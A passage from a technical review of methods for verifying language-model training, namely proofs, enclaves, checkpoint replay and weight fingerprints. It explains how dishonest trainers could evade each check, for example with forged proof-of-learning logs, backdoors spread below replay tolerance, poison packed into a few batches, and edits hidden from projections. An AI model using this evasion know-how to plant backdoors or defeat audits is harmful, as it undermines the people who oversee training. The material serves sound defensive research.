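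The equations may also fail to express what people think they do. Xia and colleagues found this flaw in a reworked public version of zkLLM. The code did not tie the values of the weights to the claim, so the researchers could alter the weights and the proof still verified. A verifier therefore has to trust or inspect the program that turns training into equations.

Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove the finished model's loss on test texts instead of proving the training steps, so the amount of proving does not depend on how long training lasted. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the texts, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate 131 seconds of proving on one A100, plus a one-off commitment to the weights. They calculated the 131 seconds by adding separate timings and interpolations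 for the main operations, and did not time a complete proof.

Such a proof establishes less than a proof of training. It can show that a fine-tuned model improved on medical text, for example, but not how many steps the trainer ran or on which data. It would not reveal a backdoor unless the auditor happened to choose a text containing the trigger. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of the model's safety or origin.

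### Proving only some of the steps

To reduce the amount of proving, Xia and colleagues propose that the trainer commit to its state throughout the run and later prove only randomly chosen steps. The same detection formula applies as for replay, so 29 proofs are enough for a 95% chance of catching a trainer who tampered with a tenth of the steps. With VeriLoRA at 13 billion parameters, proving 29 steps takes 2.6 hours, compared with 38 days for all 10,000.

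Nobody has yet settled how to combine ordinary training with these proofs. The trainer normally uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits, while the proof uses fixed-point numbers. Proving a sampled step would therefore produce slightly different weights from those in the record. Either the verifier has to accept a tolerance, as in replay, or the trainer has to run the whole job in a format that suits the proof. Xia and colleagues also leave open how far the overhead of the constant commitments can be reduced and how much the trainer should store.

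### Training inside an enclave

A secure enclave keeps other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing the program inside it. The chip can also sign a hash of the program it has loaded, using a key that the manufacturer controls, which is called remote attestation. If the whole training program runs inside the enclave, one signature identifies the code used for every step, and nobody has to recompute the steps. The guarantee fails if the chip has a flaw that lets the trainer break into the enclave.

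Memory was the main obstacle in early enclaves. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020) point out in *GOAT* that Intel's SGX set aside a small protected area of memory, and programs that needed more became much slower. Newer designs such as AMD's SEV protect an entire virtual machine. Ge and colleagues, whose system checks differentially private training during the run, used such a virtual machine with 64 processor cores and 512 GB of memory. This removed the memory problem, but ordinary processors are slow at training, so their language models took 8 to 9 times as long to train. An image model took about 20 times as long. Both figures are estimates from timings of a few steps or less.

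Graphics chips with their own enclaves would remove that obstacle, but most chips in use have weak enclaves or none. Ge and colleagues report that Nvidia's V100, A100 and RTX 4090 have no such protection. The H100 and H200 do, but they exchange data with the rest of the machine through encrypted buffers, which slows training substantially. The slowdown is worst in large runs, because the chips have to exchange gradients at every step. Only recent platforms, such as Nvidia's B200, fully support protected training across processor and graphics chips, and data centres replace their hardware slowly.

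### GOAT and the move to sampled steps

GOAT still uses the slow enclave but runs most of the computation on an ordinary graphics chip. The client sends encrypted training data to the enclave, which decrypts it and chooses the batch and the random numbers for each step. The graphics chip runs the forward and backward passes and returns the gradient. The enclave then applies the update, so the official copy of the weights never leaves its control.

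The trainer controls the graphics chip and could return a false gradient, so at randomly chosen steps the enclave saves what it needs to repeat the calculation and queues the check. Training continues while the enclave works through the queue. At the end, the enclave signs the model only if every check passed. The client has to trust the enclave and supply clean data, because GOAT does not look for poisoned examples in the original set. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues found this method 2 to 20 times faster than training entirely inside the enclave.

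### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

GOAT can check a step with less computation than repeating it, using Freivalds' test. Suppose the graphics chip returns C as the product of two matrices A and B. The enclave picks a random vector r, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If C is correct, the two match.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the chip returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 2), A(Br) is (63, 143) and Cr is (63, 145), so the check detects the error. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43) and the check misses it. This is why r must be random and must not be available to the chip before it returns C.

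If the enclave draws each entry of r from a set of s values in a finite field, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/s, and k independent repeats reduce this bound to 1/sᵏ. The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while one round of the test takes about 50 million.

In practice, the gain was much smaller. On VGG, a family of image models, checks with the test ran up to twice as fast as full checks. The test speeds up only the matrix products, and the enclave must also store the products that the chip reported. The guarantee holds only for exact arithmetic, so floating-point results must be either converted to whole numbers or checked with some tolerance for error.

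### How many steps GOAT has to check

Suppose the attacker corrupts each of the run's B steps with probability p_c, and the client wants to catch the attack with probability p_i. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues show that the checking rate p_v should satisfy

p_v > (log(1 − p_i) / log(1 − p_c) − 1) / B

The chance that n random checks all miss is (1 − p_c)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − p_i and solving for n gives the ratio of logarithms. Dividing by B converts the number of checks into a share of the steps.

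With 100,000 steps, a target of 99.9% and 1% of the steps corrupted, the ratio is about 687, so the enclave needs to check only 0.7% of the run. If the attacker corrupts just one step on average, p_c is 1 in 100,000 and the bound comes to 6.9. A checking rate cannot exceed 1, so sampling cannot meet the target. (The bound goes so far above 1 because it treats corruption as random. With one corrupted step expected, there is a 37% chance that the run contains none, and no amount of checking can find one. If exactly one step is corrupt, the enclave has to check 99.9% of the steps.)

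GOAT is therefore designed to make attacks on a few steps useless. The enclave clips every gradient, cutting large values down to a narrow range, before it updates the weights. One false gradient can move the model only slightly, so an attacker has to cheat on many steps, which gives the enclave more chances to detect the cheating. This works only because the enclave applies the updates. In ordinary replay schemes, the trainer holds the weights and can change them without going through a gradient.

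Clipping does not prevent backdoors. Even with the range cut to 0.0001, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues obtained 124 backdoored traffic-sign models that classified at least 95% of clean images correctly and obeyed the trigger at least 85% of the time. Clipping was meant to force an attacker to take enough false steps for sampling to catch them. It also limits honest gradients, so a client has to choose settings under which normal training still works. The experiments used image classifiers, and it is unclear whether language models would train well under such tight limits.

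### Private training on older chips

Ge and colleagues divide the work in much the same way, but their enclave also adds the noise that protects privacy. Differentially private training already clips each example's gradient, so they did not have to introduce clipping. The graphics chip clips the gradients and sends the enclave only their average.

The enclave decides whether to check a step only after the gradient has arrived, so the trainer cannot behave well just on the steps that will be checked. It releases the random seed for the noise after that decision, so the trainer cannot design a false gradient that cancels the noise. The chip then uses the seed to update its own copy of the weights, which avoids sending the whole model back at every step. As in GOAT, the checks wait in a queue, and the enclave issues a certificate only after all of them have passed.

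Checking 10% of the steps slowed training on language tasks by 4.4% to 14.9%, and checking 15% slowed it by 11.7% to 30.2%. Most of the increase is due to the speed of the enclave, which takes roughly 8 to 9 times as long to check a step as the graphics chip takes to run one. At 10%, the enclave is busy 80% to 90% of the time and keeps up, but at 15% it falls behind and the graphics chip has to wait. More processor cores would allow a higher rate.

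The two kinds of chip round differently, so the enclave has to accept small differences, and a trainer could use each one to hide a small push towards a better but less private model. Ge and colleagues keep a running total of the differences in checked steps and stop the run if it passes a limit. When a difference is unusually large, the enclave repeats the calculation with more digits before it decides, and it allows only a set number of such cases. From these limits, they calculate that a trainer in their tests could use the tolerance to gain roughly the effect of ten fully forged steps or less over a whole run, with a 5% chance that a trainer exceeds this limit and still passes. The tolerance lowers the chance of detecting an attack equal to 40 forged steps from 98.5% to about 96%.

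Ge and colleagues based their threshold of 50 forged steps on attacks meant to make the model more accurate. A trainer who wanted to expose one particular person could do far more damage with the same number of steps. In the paper's worst-case calculation, the privacy loss could grow by a factor in the hundreds. Ge and colleagues argue that a company has little reason to do this, since it would not improve the model. A regulator who worries about malice rather than cost-cutting would need a higher checking rate.

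The language tests used GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which are small by today's standards, with LoRA and a single graphics chip. LoRA keeps the gradient small, so the chip sends little data to the enclave at each step. In full training of a model with billions of parameters, the chip would have to send billions of numbers per step, and the enclave would have to apply an equally large update, even at steps it does not check.

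## Saving checkpoints and replaying the segments between them

Proofs and enclaves are still too slow for the full training of a large model, so the remaining option is to save checkpoints and replay the training between them. Much of the research on this approach follows *Proof-of-Learning* by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), which describes two uses. The owner of a stolen model could show that they had trained it, and a company that splits training among outside workers could check what each worker sends back. In an ownership dispute, a cheater has the finished weights and invents a training history for them.

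### Proof-of-learning

The trainer keeps a log of the model's weights at regular intervals. For every step, the log also records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples and settings such as the learning rate. The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. A thief who copied the log would have a later timestamp than the owner.

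The verifier first checks the starting weights. Otherwise, a thief could present stolen weights as a random starting point, train for a few more steps and log only those. New models start from random numbers drawn from a known distribution, so the verifier tests statistically whether the first weights fit it. The test is sensitive, rejecting one image classifier's weights after an average of seven training steps and another's after a single step. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own log.

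The verifier then measures how far the weights moved in each segment and replays a fixed number of segments per epoch, taking those with the largest movements. Jia and colleagues chose these because honest training usually moves the weights a little at a time, while a forger who joins two unrelated stretches of training leaves a jump. A segment passes if the replayed weights are within a set distance of the recorded ones. This distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all weights.

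To make distances comparable, Jia and colleagues divide them by the distance between two models trained independently on the same task. A score of 1 means that the replay is no closer to the record than an unrelated model would be. On a small image classifier, replaying one step at a time gave scores of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run of 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and the same order of data, gave 0.955 because of rounding differences alone.

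Turning on the software's deterministic mode reduced the error for the whole run to 0.569, but it slowed training and lowered the model's accuracy by more than one percentage point. Saving a checkpoint once per epoch, every 390 steps, gave an even smaller error without changing how the model trained. Many trainers already save checkpoints that often.

Over many epochs, even a small sample of replays can reveal nearly all of the training data to the verifier. If the verifier replays 3% of each epoch and the trainer reshuffles the examples each time, the formula in *Proof-of-Learning* implies that the verifier sees about 9% of the dataset over three epochs but 99.8% over 200. Language models are usually trained for only a few epochs, so the share of their data revealed stays close to the share of training checked.

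### How false logs passed

Zhang and colleagues soon reported that a forger could pass these checks with less work than training. Their main attack placed invented checkpoints so close together that the gap between neighbours fell within the tolerance, then altered the training examples so that a replay hardly moved the weights. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, repeated the attack and found that it worked only with long segments and a loose tolerance. The verifier sets both, so it could block the attack by asking for more frequent checkpoints. They also found two attacks that take less work and that shorter segments do not stop.

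In the first attack, the forger draws a straight line from some starting weights to the stolen weights and places closely spaced checkpoints along it. The forger records a learning rate of almost zero in the log, so the weights barely change when the verifier replays a segment. The next recorded checkpoint is only slightly further along the line, so the difference between it and the replayed weights is within the tolerance and the segment passes. Each invented segment takes the forger less computing than one forward pass through the model, and the log passes even if the verifier replays every segment.

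The second attack exploits the rule for choosing segments. Suppose the verifier replays the five segments in each epoch where the weights change most. The forger really trains for five segments per epoch, using a high learning rate so that these have the largest changes, and fakes the rest by interpolating linearly between checkpoints. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the verifier picked the five genuine segments every time. It would have found the fake ones only by replaying more than five.

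### What remains of the method

The first attack works because the tolerance stays the same however little the weights move. Fang and colleagues therefore tried a tolerance that shrinks when the weights move less. Under this rule, the difference between record and replay must be smaller than both the recorded update and the replayed one, which also keeps the directions of the two updates within 60 degrees of each other. The rule stopped every attack they tested. They could not prove that it is the tightest workable rule, because nobody has a precise model of how rounding noise behaves during training.

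A similar measure appears in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023). If a segment runs from W₀ to W₁ in the record and the replay ends at Ŵ, the error is

‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / [½ (‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)]

where ‖ ‖ stands for distance. The bottom line is the average distance that the recorded and replayed weights travelled. An honest segment scores close to 0. In the attack with a near-zero learning rate, Ŵ is almost equal to W₀, so the top line is the full recorded movement and the bottom line is half of it. The score is 2, the highest possible.

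The verifier can counter the second attack by choosing segments at random after the trainer has committed to the log. Making a segment look large then doesn't make the verifier any more likely to choose it.

The trainer also needs to commit to its data before the verifier chooses a segment. Otherwise, it might construct examples that make the replay match the saved checkpoint. Choi and colleagues also derive the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, combined with a short number that the trainer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing one example changes both. The trainer cannot design an example to push the weights in a chosen direction because it doesn't know what the weights will be when the example comes up. This does not work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces its training data during the run.

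A client that orders a fine-tuning job usually fixes the starting model, the data and the learning-rate schedule in advance, so the trainer cannot claim a near-zero learning rate or a convenient starting point. The forgeries above are therefore a bigger problem for ownership claims than for outsourced training. In ownership disputes, the forger may know the final weights, and no one has proved that finding a valid history for them takes at least as much computation as training. Fang and colleagues tried reordering the data and inventing new examples, but neither method brought a model close to the target weights.

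Replay has been good at detecting undeclared data. Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. In some runs they secretly added data to one segment, either 5% more as computer code or 50% more as ordinary web text. When they replayed that segment with only the declared data, the result differed from the record by clearly more than honest repeats differed from each other. Their method still misses additions as small as a handful of poisoned examples, as well as small direct edits to the weights. It also works only if the altered segment is replayed, so they propose tests that need less computation to help choose which segment to replay.

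### Choosing the recording interval

Frequent checkpoints make each replay short, but the chips may have to wait while the state is copied. In *CHECKMATE*, Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the delay for a GPT-3-style model on four machines, where a normal step took 1.77 seconds. Pausing to save after every step made training take 9.5 times as long. With PyTorch's distributed saving, in which each machine writes part of the checkpoint while training continues, it still took 3.5 times as long.

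Saving a checkpoint at every step would slow training by an estimated 28% for a run the size of Llama-3-405B, which Meta trained on about 16,000 GPUs. This estimate is based on Meta's technical report, not on a measurement. The relative delay is smaller than on four machines, but still substantial for such an expensive run.

Trainers already save checkpoints so they can recover when machines fail. Meta reported 419 failures during the Llama 3 run, and each one forces the trainer to repeat everything since the last save. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that saving every 32 steps would waste the least compute, though still more than 300,000 GPU hours. Saving every 30 minutes, as an earlier Meta system did, would waste about 1.7 million GPU hours.

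To recover from a failure, the trainer needs only the latest checkpoint, but a verifier who samples segments after training may need any of them, so the trainer has to keep them all. If the weights and AdamW's two averages are stored at four bytes per number, one checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 4.9 TB.

Checkmate, a system built by Bhardwaj and colleagues, removes the delay by saving checkpoints without using the GPUs. During training, the GPUs already send gradients to one another over the network. Checkmate has the network switches send an extra copy to a separate group of CPUs, which apply the same optimizer update and so always hold the current state. With 12 training machines, Checkmate saved a checkpoint at every step with practically no slowdown. A verifier would still need to store all those checkpoints. The verifier would also have to replay steps to check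 whether the gradients came from the declared data, because the copied state shows only that the optimizer was applied to the gradients that were sent.

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the two costs balance. Let T be the number of steps in the run, c the recording interval, h the delay per checkpoint measured in training steps, and n the number of segments the verifier replays. The trainer saves T/c checkpoints, which costs T·h/c steps. The verifier replays n segments of c steps each. Together they spend

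T·h/c + n·c

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when T·h/c² = n, or

c = √(T·h/n)

Suppose a training run has 100,000 steps and saving each checkpoint delays it by half a step. Replaying 29 segments gives a 95% chance of catching a trainer who falsified a tenth of all segments. Saving and replay then take the least total time with a checkpoint about every 42 steps. Each takes about as long as 1,200 steps, for a total of 2.4% of the run.

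| Delay per checkpoint, in steps | Basis | Best interval | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | Estimate for Llama-3-405B by Bhardwaj and colleagues | 31 steps | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | Illustration above | 42 steps | 2.4% |
| 2.5 | PyTorch's distributed saving on four machines | 93 steps | 5.4% |
| 8.5 | Pausing for every save on four machines | 171 steps | 9.9% |

The third row is probably too pessimistic because the delay was measured with a save at every step. When saves are further apart, more of each one can finish in the background.

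Halving or doubling the interval from its best value raises the total overhead by only a quarter, from 2.4% to 3% in the main example. Who bears the overhead matters more than the exact interval, because the trainer does the saving and would like long intervals, while the verifier does the replay and would like short ones. If the verifier relied on checkpoints that the trainer already saved every 400 steps, it would add no overhead to training, but 29 replays would take 11,600 steps, or 11.6% of the run.

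Storage is another reason to use longer intervals. Saving every 42 steps leaves about 2,400 checkpoints of 4.9 TB each, or nearly 12,000 TB in total. Converting the price of that space into training steps and adding it to h lengthens the best interval.

Choi and colleagues suggest a way for the trainer to save few checkpoints while the verifier replays only a short segment. The verifier picks a long segment and asks the trainer to rerun it, saving checkpoints more often. The verifier then picks one of the resulting shorter segments, and they repeat the process until a segment is short enough for the verifier to replay.

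### AFTUNE's grid of blocks

For a large model, even one step can be too big for the verifier's hardware. The enclave that Jin and colleagues used had 16 GB of memory, but the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model take about 28 GB in the 16-bit format they trained in. Their system, AFTUNE, therefore divides the run by layers as well as by steps. One block might be the work that four neighbouring layers do during eight steps.

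The trainer records the values that enter and leave each block. At every step, it saves and hashes the outputs that each group of layers passes to the next and the gradients that come back. It hashes the weights and optimizer state only at the first and last step of a block. Everything else inside the block can be computed from these values, so the trainer doesn't need to save it. The trainer stores and hashes the values shared by neighbouring blocks only once.

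Hashing billions of numbers in sequence would delay training, so AFTUNE splits each array into pieces of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, hashes the pieces in parallel on the GPU, and then hashes the list of results on the CPU.

To check a block, the enclave loads the weights and optimizer state from its first step and compares their hashes with those the trainer committed. For each step, it then does the following:

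1. It loads the recorded inputs, checks their hashes and runs the layers forward. The outputs must match the recorded outputs within the tolerance.
2. It loads the recorded gradients arriving from the layers above and runs the backward pass. The gradients it passes down must match as well.
3. It updates its own copy of the weights and moves on to the next step.

At the end of the block, the weights must match the committed weights within the tolerance. Because every step starts from recorded inputs and gradients, rounding errors carry over between steps only through the weights and optimizer state.

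AFTUNE also saves storage by keeping the full weights at only some block edges, by default every eighth one. If the client picks a block between saved states, the provider rebuilds the missing weights by rerunning training from the last saved state. Their hash must match the committed one exactly, so the provider must repeat the calculation bit for bit on the same kind of hardware. Some layers use GPU routines whose results vary slightly from run to run, so AFTUNE puts these layers in their own groups and saves their weights at every edge. AFTUNE requires exact repetition only on the provider's GPUs, and allows a tolerance between those GPUs and the processor that runs the enclave.

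### What larger and smaller blocks cost

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 2,048 examples. Without any recording, this took 115 seconds.

| Block size | Extra training time | Storage | Longest time to rebuild the state | Enclave time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 13 s | 30 s |
| 4 layers, 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 28 s | 78 s |
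| 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 40 s | 122 s |
| All layers, 1 step | 64% | 553 GB | 145 s | Does not fit in the enclave |

The last row shows a comparison system that records the whole model at every step. Larger blocks mean fewer edges, so the trainer spends less time hashing and needs less storage, but each check takes longer.

The run has 128 steps and the model has 40 layers, which makes between 80 and 640 blocks, depending on their size. At the times in the table, one enclave would need 2.7 to 5.3 hours to check every block this way, while the job itself took under two minutes on the GPU.

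Sampling makes the method practical, especially for longer jobs. The client in the first section paid for three passes over 100,000 examples, which would take nearly five hours of training at the same speed. The client would still need only about 29 checks, or 14 to 59 minutes in one enclave, to have a 95% chance of catching a provider who skipped a tenth of the work. Several enclaves could share the checks. However, storage grows with the length of the job and would reach 26 to 45 TB.

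These figures are for plain gradient descent, an optimizer with less to store and hash than AdamW. Jin and colleagues could not fit Qwen3-14B with AdamW in their GPU memory. On Llama-3.1-8B with the middle block size, switching to AdamW raised the extra training time from 21% to 33%, the storage from 146 to 207 GB and the enclave time per block from 48 to 83 seconds. Most language-model fine-tuning uses AdamW or something similar, so a client should expect higher overheads than those in the table. LoRA reduces the overheads, with extra training time of 13% to 14% on Qwen3-14B.

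### Which attacks a sample of blocks catches

Jin and colleagues also calculated how likely a sample is to catch each kind of tampering in a Llama-3.1-8B run with 2,048 examples. They assumed that the attacker knows how the run is divided into blocks and tampers with as few of them as possible. Every block in the table covers eight steps.

| Tampering | Blocks checked | Detection, 4 layers per block | Detection, 2 layers per block |
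|---|---|---|---|
| Skip half the steps | 5%, uniform | 99.3% | – |
| Skip a quarter of the steps | 5%, uniform | 87.3% | – |
| Poison 10% of the examples | 20%, uniform | 35.9% | – |
| Poison 10% of the examples | 10%, input blocks only | 97.8% | – |
| Replace every layer at one step | 20%, uniform | 87.3% | 98.0% |
| Change 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, uniform | 50.0% | 74.9% |

Uniform sampling does poorly against poisoning because the attacker can pack the 205 poisoned examples into 13 batches, which fit into two input blocks. The 98% detection rate for checking only input blocks makes sense only if the number of checks equals 10% of all blocks in the run. With eight groups of layers, that many checks cover about four-fifths of the input blocks. A client who checked a tenth of the input blocks would catch this attack only 19% of the time.

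The last two rows show that thinner blocks can make tampering easier to detect. Changing a tenth of the weights affects about three layers, which fit into one block of four layers but span two blocks of two. If the client checks the same share of blocks, detection rises from 50% to 75% with about the same amount of replay, but the trainer has to record more edges. An attacker who can do the damage within a single layer still touches only one block, however thin the blocks are.

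### How much difference to tolerate

These probabilities all assume that a tampered block fails when the enclave replays it, which depends on the tolerance. The right tolerance depends on the hardware, software and segment length, so the verifier has to measure it. Choi and colleagues did this by repeating honest segments and measuring how much the results differed.

Longer segments need a looser tolerance because rounding errors build up. In Jin and colleagues' tests with 16-bit numbers, the error in the replayed weights grew with both the number of steps and the number of layers in a block. Lengthening the segments to store fewer checkpoints therefore makes it easier for the trainer to hide a change. This puts an upper limit on the recording interval, which the cost model above does not include.

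Jin and colleagues measure the error relative to the size of the weights, while Choi and colleagues measure it relative to how far the weights moved. The difference matters in fine-tuning, which often moves the weights very little. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1% of the size of the weights and an honest segment would move them by 0.05%. A trainer who left the weights unchanged would pass a comparison of the weights alone. AFTUNE also compares outputs and gradients at every step, so a trainer who skipped the calculation would probably fail, but one who did the calculation and then applied a slightly different update might still pass.

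Jin and colleagues found that harmful changes to the weights are far larger than the rounding error by searching for the smallest change that would plant a backdoor or make the model give a chosen wrong answer. To make the attack as easy as possible, they let the attacker adjust every weight and required success on only one example. During inference, however, 16-bit rounding errors were large enough to hide some attacks. Jin and colleagues also tried two published backdoor methods, BadEdit and Concept-ROT, on four layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Both caused large deviations in the two blocks that the enclave replayed.

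This is good evidence that replay exposes a backdoor added in a single edit, provided that the verifier picks the right block. However, the tests compared the whole change with the rounding error of one block, and a trainer could spread the change over the run. If a backdoor needs a change 1,000 times larger than the tolerance, the trainer could add a thousandth of it in each of 1,000 segments, and every replay would pass. The fine-tuning job with 300,000 examples has about 1,170 segments of 16 steps, which would be enough. Jin and colleagues did not test such an attack, and later training might undo part of the change.

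A verifier could look for a pattern in the differences. Rounding errors from honest training should point in many directions and largely cancel out, while a trainer working towards a backdoor would keep pushing in the same direction. The verifier would need to replay enough segments to see the pattern, and nobody has shown how many that takes for a large model. Exact replay detects even the smallest push, because any push changes the hash, but it requires the slower, reproducible arithmetic.

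## Light checks at every step between full replays

Replaying 1% of a run leaves the other 99% unexamined. Light checks take little enough compute to run on every step, including those nobody replays. They cannot show that the trainer did a step correctly, but they can rule out some ways of cheating. A trainer who cheats in one of the remaining ways may leave more false steps for replay to find.

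If the verifier replays each step with 1% probability, it catches a single false step 1% of the time and an attack with 300 false steps 95% of the time. A light check that forces an attacker to use 300 false steps instead of one therefore improves detection as much as replaying 95% of the run would.

### A limit on the size of each gradient

Ge and colleagues use a light check in their system for differentially private training. Clipping limits each example's gradient to a fixed length C, so the average that the graphics chip sends cannot be longer than C if it is computed correctly. The enclave measures every average it receives and rejects any that exceeds C by more than one part in 10,000, a margin that allows for rounding. This takes one pass over the numbers in the gradient, far less work than computing the gradient.

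A forged gradient within the length limit C can still point in the wrong direction or be longer than an honest one. In Ge and colleagues' measurements, honest averages never exceeded 0.65C for GPT-2 or 0.38C for RoBERTa, so a forged gradient could be about 1.5 times as long as the longest honest average for GPT-2 and 2.6 times as long for RoBERTa. The limit still keeps one forged step from moving the model far, which helps explain why their attacks gained little from fewer than 50 forged steps.

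The enclave can enforce the limit because it receives the actual gradient and applies the update. Freivalds' test, which GOAT's enclave uses to check matrix products, also needs the actual values. In most replay schemes, the trainer holds the weights and gradients and sends the verifier only a record of them, so a light check is only as reliable as that record.

### Fingerprints of the weights

Liu and Sharma's system, Witnesses, records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every step. Hashing all the weights each time would be slow, as the overhead of AFTUNE shows, and hashing the largest models is difficult in itself. Witnesses therefore multiplies each weight matrix by a much narrower matrix of fixed random numbers (a projection) and hashes only the smaller result.

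If a row has just two weights, 5 and 10, and a projection records 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, the result is 11. If someone changes the 5 to a 9, the result becomes 13.4. To keep it at 11, they would also have to change the 10 to a 7. With one recorded number per row, a change can go undetected only if it alters at least two weights in the row.

If the projection records l numbers per row, any change that leaves all of them the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row. For example, if l is 1% of the row's length, a row of 2,048 weights yields 21 numbers, so the check always detects an edit to 21 or fewer weights in that row.

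The system uses a different hash for the optimizer state, with fresh secret random numbers each time. It hashes each batch of data as a whole and also hashes every short window of text in it. Anyone can later check whether the declared data contained a particular passage, such as a question from a public benchmark. The check finds only exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrase.

### From fingerprints to a certificate

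A sealed program on the trainer's machine builds the certificate. At each step it does the following:

1. It records the fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch.
2. After the update, it records the fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It hashes these together with the previous record and turns the hash into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.01 or less, it selects the step for replay.
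4. For a selected step, it reruns the agreed update from the saved starting state. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, the full optimizer state and the value of one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once. Each record contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can remove or reorder records without breaking the chain.

The verifier checks that the chain is intact, that each step's starting fingerprints match the previous step's ending fingerprints, and that the delivered model matches the full hash of the weights in the certificate. If a trainer edits the weights between two recorded steps, the fingerprints no longer match. The trainer can avoid this mismatch by making the edit within a recorded step. The fingerprints then record the altered weights, so only replay can expose the edit.

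The certificate also fixes the update program, and the system measures the program's size. Otherwise a trainer could hide a dataset inside the program and train on it without listing it in any batch.

Here the trainer's own machine does the replay, on the same chips that ran the original step, whereas in the previous section's schemes the verifier or an enclave did it. The verifier needs no graphics chip and doesn't have to see intermediate weights. In Liu and Sharma's tests, one ordinary processor core could check the certificate as it arrived, using a constant amount of memory.

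### What the certificate costs

On a language model with 2.02 billion parameters, split across two H100 chips, Witnesses increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. These figures include replaying 1% of the steps, which adds only about 1% to the computing. In a breakdown for a smaller model, most of the overhead came from writing the certificate and from copying the optimizer state to the machine's main memory at every step, in case the program selected that step for replay.

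Liu and Sharma suggest copying the state less often and replaying from the last copy, much as a verifier replays from the last checkpoint. If a copy costs γ, a replayed step costs ε, the replay rate is p and the system makes a copy every N steps, the average cost per step is

γ/N + ½pε(N − 1)

not counting the replay of the selected step itself. Suppose a copy takes a tenth as long as a training step. At a replay rate of 1%, copying at every step costs 10% of the training time. Copying at every fifth step costs 2% for the copies and 2% for the extra replay.

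### Detection by type of attack

| Attack | What Liu and Sharma did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training data | Added, removed or replaced text throughout the run | Near-certain detection at amounts that earlier research had found harmful |
| Corrupted weights | Made random changes throughout a model with 100 million parameters | Near-certain detection |
| Edit to one part of the model | Changed single components by between 0.001% and 10% | Fingerprint changed whenever the edit clearly affected the outputs |
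| Edit designed to keep the fingerprint | Adjusted the model to answer differently on chosen texts while holding the fingerprint steady | Fingerprint still changed in every case shown |

The last two rows show whether an edit changes the fingerprint, not how often a 1% replay rate would find the edit. If the trainer makes the edit inside a recorded step, someone still has to recompute that step to know what the fingerprint should have been.

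In the final row, the attacker restricted the edits to directions that the projection does not record. Such edits would not change the fingerprint in exact arithmetic, so the detections probably depended on rounding errors, and a more careful attacker might avoid detection.

### When all the poison sits in one step

The near-certain detection of undeclared data depends on the attacker spreading it evenly over the run. If all of it is in one step, replaying 1% of steps catches it 1% of the time, however many poisoned examples there are.

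A single training step can include hundreds of poisoned examples. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on batches of 491,520 tokens (the word pieces a language model reads), enough for 480 texts of 1,024 tokens. The published backdoor attack that Jin and colleagues analysed used 1,401 poisoned examples, which would fit into three such batches with one example per text.

| How the attacker places 1,401 examples | False steps | Detection at 1% replay |
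|---|---|---|
| One per step | 1,401 | over 99.99% |
| About five per step | 300 | 95% |
| 14 per step | about 100 | 63% |
| Packed into full batches | 3 | 3% |

Packing may weaken the attack, because three steps move the weights only a little and later training may undo part of the effect. An attacker could put the poisoned steps near the end of the run, although the learning rate is usually low by then. Liu and Sharma did not test packed attacks, so nobody knows how much of the effect would survive.

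They argue that an attacker who kept restarting the run would need about 100 complete training runs to get a clean certificate by luck, but that figure applies to an attack with about 460 false steps. An attack with one false step would pass on the first attempt 99% of the time.

Direct edits to the weights can be even harder to catch. Suppose the trainer computes an honest update and then adds an edit in directions that the projection does not record. If the program replays that step, the fingerprint and the optimizer state both match, and only comparing one random weight can reveal the edit. If the edit alters a tenth of all the weights, the chance of detection is 1 in 1,000, because the step has a 1% chance of being replayed and the compared weight has a 10% chance of being an altered one. For an edit to 22 weights in a model of 2 billion, the chance is about 1 in 10 billion. Liu and Sharma's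 security proof allows for such edits, so its worst-case guarantee is very weak.

Comparing a full hash of the weights at the replayed steps would bring the chance of detection back to 1% for any edit, provided the replay repeats the arithmetic exactly. Hashing the weights at one step in a hundred should add little computation.

### How much depends on the sealed program

The sealed program chooses which steps to replay, runs the replays and signs the results on a machine that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy the program's secret keys, change its code or imitate it. A trainer who extracted the keys could work out in advance which steps would be replayed and cheat only on the others, regardless of the replay rate.

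The security proof assumes a strong link between the program and the certificate, such as a zero-knowledge proof that the program ran correctly. The timed version instead uses white-box cryptography, which hides keys inside deliberately scrambled code and runs much faster. The 19% overhead therefore comes from a version that the security proof does not cover.

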